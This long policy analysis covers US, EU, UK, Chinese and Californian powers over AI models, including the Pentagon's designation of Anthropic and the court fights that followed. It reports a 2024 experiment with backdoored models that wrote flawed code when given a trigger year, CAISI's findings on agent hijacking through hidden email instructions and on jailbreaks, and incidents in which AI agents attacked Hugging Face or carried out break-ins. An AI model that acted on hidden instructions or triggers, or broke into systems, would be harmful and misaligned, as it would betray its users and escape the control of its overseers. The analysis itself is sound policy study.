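In mid-November 2026 BIS issued an interim final rule on remote access. The rule takes effect without waiting for public comments and, according to BIS (2026), covers access to advanced "super intelligence" chips and servers, using the administration's term for AI. It is meant to stop customers from getting round existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Kurland (2026), in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, identifies China as the target. The law firm Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), likewise describes controls on semiconductors and on certain activities of foreign data centres.

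BIS's announcement does not mention querying a model on an American server. The rule may also be easier to defend legally than the June letter. Chips in a foreign data centre have already left the United States, so BIS had authority over the shipment and can attach conditions to how the buyer uses them, whereas Fable 5's weights never left the country. Still, the rule shows that BIS is willing to regulate some remote access without waiting for Congress, which makes it harder to argue that the agency thinks it needs the pending bill.

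That bill had reached the Senate Banking Committee by January and was still there in June, according to Policy Soup's *Remote Access Security Act*. There is no sign of later progress, and the bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

BIS could also use its existing powers to write a public rule for models. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list for new items that BIS is still deciding how to classify. Officials could publish technical thresholds there, so every developer would know which models were covered. Anthropic and OpenAI would then face the same rule, and neither would have to guess its obligations from a private letter sent to the other.

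The Remote Access Security Act would settle only part of the dispute if it passed. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* summarises the bill's central definition as a foreign person's access, over a network, to an item under US jurisdiction. The programmer in Toronto could then no longer argue that using a controlled model over the internet fell outside export law. But Commerce would still have to show that Fable 5 was a controlled item, and that a danger from a few countries justified a licence requirement in Canada.

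## Keeping a developer's models out of government systems

A government can keep a model out of its own systems without banning its sale. This usually takes no special power, because an agency that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else. A supply-chain risk designation also stops other contractors from using that supplier in their government work.

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic had refused to allow the use of its Claude models in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It was the first American company to be designated this way, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions about the designation. Governments have also kept Chinese models out of their systems, mostly because of where the developers are based.

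### The two statutes

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws. Both require officials to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure would reasonably suffice.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2011) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Defense Secretary | The head of the agency |
| Whose sabotage counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
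| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | A defined class of information technology |
| Other steps | Consult procurement officials; notify Congress | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, afterwards if the case is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |

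On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and told them to add the ban to current and future contracts. A contractor that had built Claude into a military intelligence system would have to remove Claude.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a much broader ban on 27 February, writing that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Government lawyers later retreated from this in the California case. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the court that section 3252 still let contractors use Claude for work outside the Pentagon. They said contractors could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, as long as Anthropic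 was not a formal subcontractor. To forbid that too, the Pentagon would have to act separately from the designation.

### From contract talks to a designation

*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling of 27 August in the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had not treated those terms as a security risk.

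In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

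Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth signed the formal determination.

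Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms, claimed "an approval role" in operational decisions, became more hostile in the press and questioned the use of its technology in an active operation.

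### The California ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against it for protected speech, denied it a hearing beforehand, and violated section 3252. Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic exceeded what the statute allowed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban.

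Much of the ruling concerns what Anthropic can technically do to a model after delivery. The company gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a deployed model. A delivered model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but still argued that it could not trust Anthropic.

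Lin did not believe that officials feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract that "we are very close here". In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it, according to news reports cited in the ruling. An intelligence agency would be unlikely to install software from a company it thought might sabotage it.

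Lin accepted that the Pentagon can choose its own suppliers. But the statute required a finding on less intrusive measures, and neither the memo nor the letters to Congress described any that officials had considered.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He agreed with Lin that courts can review national security decisions, but argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

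### The appeals court's ruling

The section 4713 case went directly to the appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with the military's choice of AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

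On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He relied on three facts:

- Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude so that it will not perform certain tasks.
- These restrictions had, more than once, stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
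- A dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation overseas, which left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would do what it needed.

Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation to deny or disrupt its use. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Katsas as concluding that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design a future Claude to refuse tasks that the contract permitted. On this reading, the section can apply even if the supplier is not a spy and has no secret way into the system.

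He also rejected the constitutional claims. The Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then given it a fair chance to respond. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reconsidered the designation and upheld it in early June.

On free speech, Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no link between the campaigning and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his argument, which relies on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for restrictions since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a contract. Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons,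 and the Pentagon kept negotiating. The Pentagon acted only after Amodei refused the contract term.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the free-speech question.

### Where the two courts disagree

The courts' different rulings on the statutes are compatible, because "any person" is plainly broader than "an adversary". But the courts looked at the same events and drew opposite conclusions about retaliation.

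Katsas's timeline is good evidence of why the talks collapsed when they did, but weaker evidence of why the Pentagon then chose a designation rather than simply ending the contract. Michael's memo partly explains that choice, because it lists Anthropic's hostility in the press among the things that had raised the risk, although a company's complaints to reporters have little bearing on whether its software will work. Hegseth's post also mixed the contract dispute with attacks on the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". It seems likely that the refusal caused the break and that resentment made the response harsher.

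The judges also treated the same incidents differently. In one known case of Claude refusing government work, the ordinary commercial version declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin found nothing malicious or even negligent in this. In a comment to a software vendor, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

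The majority's argument about training is stronger. The developer trains refusals into the model before delivery, so Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot access a deployed model does not fully answer it. The Pentagon tests each model first, but a test can miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. Michael also testified that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two prohibitions. A commander could reasonably find that unacceptable during an attack.

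That was a good reason to stop using Claude for such work, but a weaker one for a designation. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued in May that the government could just decline to do business with the company. Sharon Swingle, for the government, replied that the Pentagon had to act quickly. Declining to buy Claude would not have removed it from contractors' products, so the Pentagon needed something more. But its lawyers had told the California court that it could direct contractors not to use Claude without relying on the section 3252 designation. An ordinary contract clause might therefore have achieved most of what the Pentagon needed without labelling Anthropic a security threat.

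A 180-day removal period is also a little hard to reconcile with claims of urgency, though removing a tool abruptly from military systems during a conflict could be dangerous too.

The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests and might add refusals later. CCIA, a trade body whose members include large technology companies, called the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). A developer that wants Pentagon work now has a reason to accept whatever use terms officials propose, because refusing them may count as evidence of a security risk.

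### Laws written with foreign adversaries in mind

Congress passed the older law after a foreign intelligence service got into classified Pentagon networks with malware on a USB drive, according to Lawfare. The Pentagon's own instructions from 2012 described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The last phrase could include an American saboteur, but an American company that openly refuses a contract term is a poor fit, because "sabotage" and "subvert" suggest covert action and Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not permit.

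The 2018 law is harder to confine to foreigners, because Congress wrote "any person" where it could have repeated "adversary". Its history still suggests a focus on foreign threats. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* found only one earlier public use, in 2025, against Acronis AG, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties, and it covered only contracts with the intelligence agencies. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own statements show which threats it had in mind. The criticism is fair up to a point, but judges who put the text first will usually give more weight to the words Congress enacted than to statements about them.

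Foreign ties were not central to the government's case. The reasons Lin quotes from Michael's memo concern Anthropic's terms, its attitude and its control over its models, and none involves a foreign owner, investor or employee. The Pentagon had also had a good opportunity to look for such ties, since vetting for a facility clearance normally covers foreign ownership and influence. Anthropic got its clearance even though SK Telecom had already invested in it in 2023.

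### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. That is a small sample, and full rehearings are rare.

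Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling. The government had already appealed Lin's temporary order of March, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief to the Washington court. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' Pentagon work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and with those contractors on non-Pentagon work. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars, but that figure would be hard to check because customers may leave for several reasons.

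### Chinese models as a service and as a download

An agency can use a Chinese model by sending prompts to the developer's app or API, or by downloading the weights and running them on its own machines.

| Concern | Service hosted in China | Weights on the agency's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the prompts? | The provider, which Chinese authorities can compel to hand over data | The agency |
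| Can the developer change or withdraw the model? | Yes, at any time | No |
| Can answers carry a political slant? | Yes, from training or added filters | Yes, from training |
| Can outsiders manipulate the model? | Yes, if its defences are weak | Yes, unless the agency adds its own |
| Can it contain hidden behaviour? | Yes | Yes |

Downloading a model's weights removes the risks of spying on prompts and sudden loss of access, if the agency also checks the software that runs the weights. An American cloud company can offer much the same protection by hosting a Chinese model on servers in the United States.

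Hidden behaviour is the hardest concern to rule out. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained test models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A developer could in principle do something similar to a model before publishing it, and a tester who did not know the trigger could easily miss it. The experiment is not evidence that any Chinese company has done this.

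Katsas's argument about Claude also applies to DeepSeek. Anthropic and DeepSeek can't change a model that already runs on a customer's isolated machine, but they decide beforehand how it will behave. The worry is greater with DeepSeek because the Chinese government can pressure the company, and because a hidden trigger would do more damage than a refusal the developer has announced.

### What CAISI found

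CAISI published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models in September 2025. One test measured agent hijacking, in which a malicious instruction hidden in a source such as an email takes over a model working on a user's behalf. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

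With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

The hijacking result matters most for an agency, because a civil servant who asks a model to summarise an inbox has no wish to jailbreak it, but a stranger can send that inbox a malicious email. The weakness is in the model's weights, so it remains when the agency runs the model itself, though the agency can filter incoming text and limit what the model can do. These models are more than a year old, so an agency needs newer tests to judge a current model. GLM-5.2, a newer model, refused most plainly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, even under jailbreaks.

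These results could justify a security standard that any model, American or Chinese, would have to meet. None of them shows a backdoor or a deliberate attempt to harm American users.

### Bans and the House report

Existing bans target developers by nationality or by name. In January 2025 Texas became the first state to ban DeepSeek from government devices, and New York and Virginia followed in February. These bans mainly cover the hosted app, which poses the clearest risk to data. The defence authorisation act for 2026 goes further. It requires the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its backer, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and bars contractors from using it in Pentagon work.

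On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called for wider limits on downloadable Chinese models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they proposed barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them. They described American companies' growing use of the Chinese models as a security risk, citing Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and warned that removing the models later would take years.

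The companies' case for using the models is mainly practical. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. The two chairs themselves acknowledged that companies choose these models for their price, quality and ease of customisation. A company that runs the weights itself can add that its customers' data never goes to China, which is a good answer to concerns about data but does not address hijacking or hidden triggers.

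A ban on using Chinese models in "federal contract work" would also need the distinction that government lawyers drew for Claude. Suppose a firm maintains software for a federal agency and uses Qwen only to answer questions on the firm's own public website. A ban on Chinese models in the product or service the agency buys would allow this, but a ban on contractors that use them anywhere would prohibit it, even though the agency has no involvement with the website. Chinese models can also be hard to trace. American companies can retrain them and sell them under new names, so a contractor may not know which model its coding tool is built on. Officials would have to require sellers to disclose the base model and decide how much retraining, if any, makes a model American.

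### Excluding a supplier for its conduct or its nationality

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for its conduct and for its influence over its own model. Anthropic could have avoided the designation by signing the contract, and it could sue over the reasons. DeepSeek has no equivalent choice, because it would still be a Chinese company even if it published its training data, fixed every weakness CAISI found and accepted all lawful uses.

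A rule based on nationality is easier to apply and harder for officials to misuse against a company they dislike, but it is only a rough guide to danger. It would exclude a harmless Chinese translation model on an isolated computer, but not an American model that a stranger can hijack with an email. It makes most sense where the danger comes from the developer's government, as with prompts stored in China or a hidden trigger that no test can find.

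A rule based on conduct can be more precise, but only if officials state the conduct that worries them and would apply the same test to other suppliers. The Pentagon judged Anthropic largely on whether it trusted the company. If it had instead required every supplier to disclose the refusals trained into its model, deliver a fixed version of the model and give notice before replacing it, Anthropic might well have passed. The Pentagon could still have bought from another supplier if it wanted a model for autonomous weapons.

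## Powers in the European Union, Britain, China and US states

The US government took Fable 5 offline using export rules not written for AI services. The European Union has a law for this purpose. Since August 2026, it has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to require a developer to withdraw a model, though the Commission has not yet done so. China screens public AI services before launch. Britain and the US states have no comparable power and rely on voluntary agreements or mandatory disclosure by developers.

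### What the EU requires before a release

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly those that could cause large-scale harm. The act presumes this risk once a developer has used more than $10^{25}$ calculations to train a model. *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after a model reaches the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so officials should often hear of a model months before its launch.

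However, Article 52 does not require approval before launch. The developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size. Even if the Commission rejects this argument, the developer may launch the model as long as it meets its other duties. It has to test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks, which include chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Executive Order 14409, by comparison, measures only cyber ability.

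Most of the relevant developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Signatories promise to write a report on each model's risks before launch and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. This gives the office a good deal of information, but most of it comes from the companies it supervises.

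In July 2026 the EU amended the act, delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. These rules cover uses such as hiring and are separate from the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July shows no change to its powers to evaluate a model or have it withdrawn.

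### How the Commission could withdraw a model

The Commission would normally start by asking the developer questions. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 of the EU AI Act.

The European Commission can demand unusually deep access to a model. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, this may include the weights, the servers that host the model, and tools to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for all the access the developer's own employees have, and can have the developer switch off logging so that the company does not learn which tests officials ran. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have this kind of access, called white-box access,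 but American testers get it only if a developer agrees.

The European Commission's *Article 93* then lets the Commission request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with the act's basic duties;
- mitigation of a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern";
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

Oddly, the text requires an evaluation only for the second, milder measure. A recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires officials to act proportionately. Before requesting any of these measures, the AI Office may hold talks with the developer, and the Commission can make promises from those talks binding.

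The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, if the developer ignores a request under Article 93, refuses access or supplies misleading information.

All this could take months. In emergencies, Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation allows interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission must identify an urgent risk of serious damage and make an initial finding that the developer has infringed the act, but it does not have to finish an evaluation first. This is the closest EU law comes to a power to block a release, and the clause sets no limit on how long a block can last.

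Its legal basis could be challenged. The Commission adopted the regulation under two clauses of the act that let it work out the details of evaluations and fining proceedings. Neither clause mentions a temporary ban, so a developer could argue that the Commission had given itself a power that the EU's legislators never granted. The Commission could cite the *Camera Care* case of 1980, in which the EU's Court of Justice found that it had an implied power to order interim measures in competition cases. That is a decent precedent, but a power to keep a product off the market in 27 countries may be too broad to imply.

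The requirement to show an infringement would matter in a case like Fable 5. Amazon's researchers showed that they could get past a safeguard, but that does not by itself show that Anthropic had failed to assess or reduce the risk. Thousands of hours of testing before launch would have helped Anthropic's defence. The Commission would have had a stronger case if Anthropic had known about the bypass and done nothing.

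Developers also have much better procedural rights in Brussels than Anthropic had in Washington. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, they are protected by a 2019 EU product-safety regulation. It requires officials to state the exact grounds for a decision and normally to give the company at least ten working days to respond, although they can skip this in an emergency. Before a fine, the company has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages. The EU's courts can review every decision, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. They can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Suing does not automatically suspend a withdrawal, so the company would have to ask the court separately for a suspension.

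### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over these models took effect on 2 August. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the requests covered how some of the most advanced developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after launch. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

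The office then had specific incidents to investigate after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Claude models carried out break-ins. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before.

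Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) relays in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November it asked for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

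On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission is not known to have evaluated a model under Article 92 and has not fined any developer under these rules.

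The main legal dispute is whether the act applies to these incidents. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Lawyers quoted in October thought the exemption covered them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

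The act's text gives the Commission's position some support. A developer must notify the Commission of a model as soon as it knows that training will cross the threshold, so the act imposes at least one duty before launch. The Commission's case is also easier to make if the agents ran on a model that was already on sale. But if the lawyers are right, the EU can do very little about a model while only its developer's staff use it, even though it could recall the same model once the public uses it.

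Staffing is a more practical limit. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's about 140 staff worked on AI safety when a member of the European Parliament asked in spring 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the campaign group Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A staff of 40 can review many documents but would struggle to run several white-box evaluations at once, even with outside experts.

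### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy used data-protection law to force out two chatbots long before the Commission had any power to act. On 31 March 2023 its data-protection authority, the Garante, announced an immediate temporary limit on OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data. It acted eleven days after a report of a breach that had exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

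The order was based on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets national authorities limit or ban the processing of personal data. Although the order did not require OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT, the company could not offer it to Italians without processing their data, so it blocked users in Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory records.

Unlike Anthropic in June 2026, OpenAI could comply without shutting down worldwide, because the order concerned users in one country, whom OpenAI could roughly identify by their IP addresses.

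The Garante also told OpenAI what it had to do to restore ChatGPT. Its *ChatGPT* (2023), issued on 12 April, set a deadline of 30 April for most of the changes. The requirements included age checks and an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the web by 15 May. The service returned on 28 April, four weeks after the ban. The shutdown of Fable 5 was shorter, but Anthropic had no clear list of conditions for the first few days.

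The second case, over DeepSeek, went differently because of the companies' reply. When the Garante asked about the chatbot's handling of personal data in January 2025, the two Chinese companies behind it answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante (2025) called this reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and imposed an order. D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* describes the order as urgent, immediate and definitive, whereas the ChatGPT order had been temporary.

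The order covered the companies' processing of Italian users' data, but not the model's weights. DeepSeek had published those, so an Italian company could still download the model and run it on its own computers. This is a sensible result for an authority concerned with personal data, but it would not help an authority worried about what the model can do.

Any EU country can use the GDPR this way. Fines can reach 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, and companies can appeal to national courts. The data-protection authority does not need to run technical tests on the model, which is why the Garante could act so quickly. But it can act only on a data-protection problem, so it would have no grounds to act against a model that is very good at writing exploits if the model handles its users' data properly.

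### Britain

The UK AI Security Institute has the technical skill to judge whether a model is dangerous, but it has no statutory basis and no legal power to stop a release. Developers submit models voluntarily. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it, the institute could neither demand the model nor delay the launch. The White House asked developers that month to withhold models from British testers, and no British law required developers to share them.

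Britain's Labour government said in July 2024 that it would legislate on developers of the most powerful models, but it had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025. A private member's bill from the Conservative peer Lord Holmes would create an AI authority. Private members' bills rarely become law without the government's support.

British officials have some indirect powers. The Information Commissioner can order a company to stop processing personal data, much as the Garante did. In October 2023 the office issued a preliminary notice that could have stopped Snap from offering its My AI chatbot to British users, and it closed the case the following May after Snap improved its risk assessment. The media regulator, Ofcom, can fine online services up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, ask a court to cut off access, but its powers concern illegal content and the protection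 of children. The National Security and Investment Act also lets ministers block a foreign takeover of a British AI company.

These laws don't address whether a model can break into a network. If UK AISI found before a launch that a model could do so and that its safeguards were easy to defeat, it could warn the developer, ministers and the US government, but the developer would still be free to launch without delay.

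### China

China is the only one of these jurisdictions where a developer needs officials' agreement before a public launch. Since 15 August 2023, providers have had to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes nearly every chatbot.

The assessment mostly concerns what the model writes. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" and including discrimination and infringement of people's rights. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones, so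 a developer cannot pass by making it refuse everything. The standard also requires checks on training data, and a developer must drop any source in which more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful.

A model could therefore give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass, whereas US officials took Fable 5 offline over a single bypass. A bad political answer embarrasses Chinese censors, but they can block the topic later. US officials fear that a single exploit could let an intruder into a hospital's computer systems. The Chinese thresholds don't measure whether a model can build an exploit, so a model could pass with a hacking ability that would alarm the NSA.

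China's rules refer to assessment and filing, but Loesel (2026) argues in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that regulators turned registration into licensing by withholding it until they were satisfied with a model's safety and politics. Loesel works for a free-market think tank in Florida and was using China to warn against a US review, so he had a reason to describe the system at its worst, but he is right on this point. Baidu, the Chinese search company, presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after the new rules had taken effect and officials had cleared a first group of services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so the system clearly does not keep the market small, although it is strict about content.

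Chinese officials can order a company that breaks the rules to correct the fault and, in serious cases, to suspend the service. They impose fines mostly under China's general laws on data and cybersecurity. A company can ask for reconsideration or sue the agency, but it has a strong reason not to, because it will need the same agency's approval for its next model.

China's rules leave a large gap in the oversight of models with dangerous abilities. They apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt models that a company develops without offering them there. On their face, they do not stop a developer from publishing a model's weights for foreigners to download, even though a chatbot using the same model may need approval in China.

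China restricts foreign ties through other laws. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, an AI agent company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In April the state planning agency reportedly prohibited the deal and told the parties to undo it. The move to Singapore did not prevent Chinese officials from intervening, and they could still put pressure on the company's founders and on any work done in China.

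Press reports in March 2026 said that officials had stopped two of the founders from leaving China during the review. A year earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid trips to the United States, and other reports said that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. None of these limits came with a public decision that an employee could challenge. Beijing was trying to limit developers' contact with foreigners, whereas the US order of 12 June was aimed at foreigners' access to a model.

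### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, and places heavier duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. Developers must publish a transparency report before releasing a new model. Large developers must include their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. They must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

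California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The bill sets no particular standard for handling such risks, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. A developer has to say whether and how it assesses them. The state therefore learns about a release but has no say in it. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to build in a kill switch, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

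Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, it counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a greater catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the law may not have required a report. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would almost certainly not have qualified.

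The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to a million dollars per violation. The fine alone would not deter a company of Anthropic's size, but a public lawsuit over safety might.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so it would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group quotes Newsom as saying the law "does a little, not enough".

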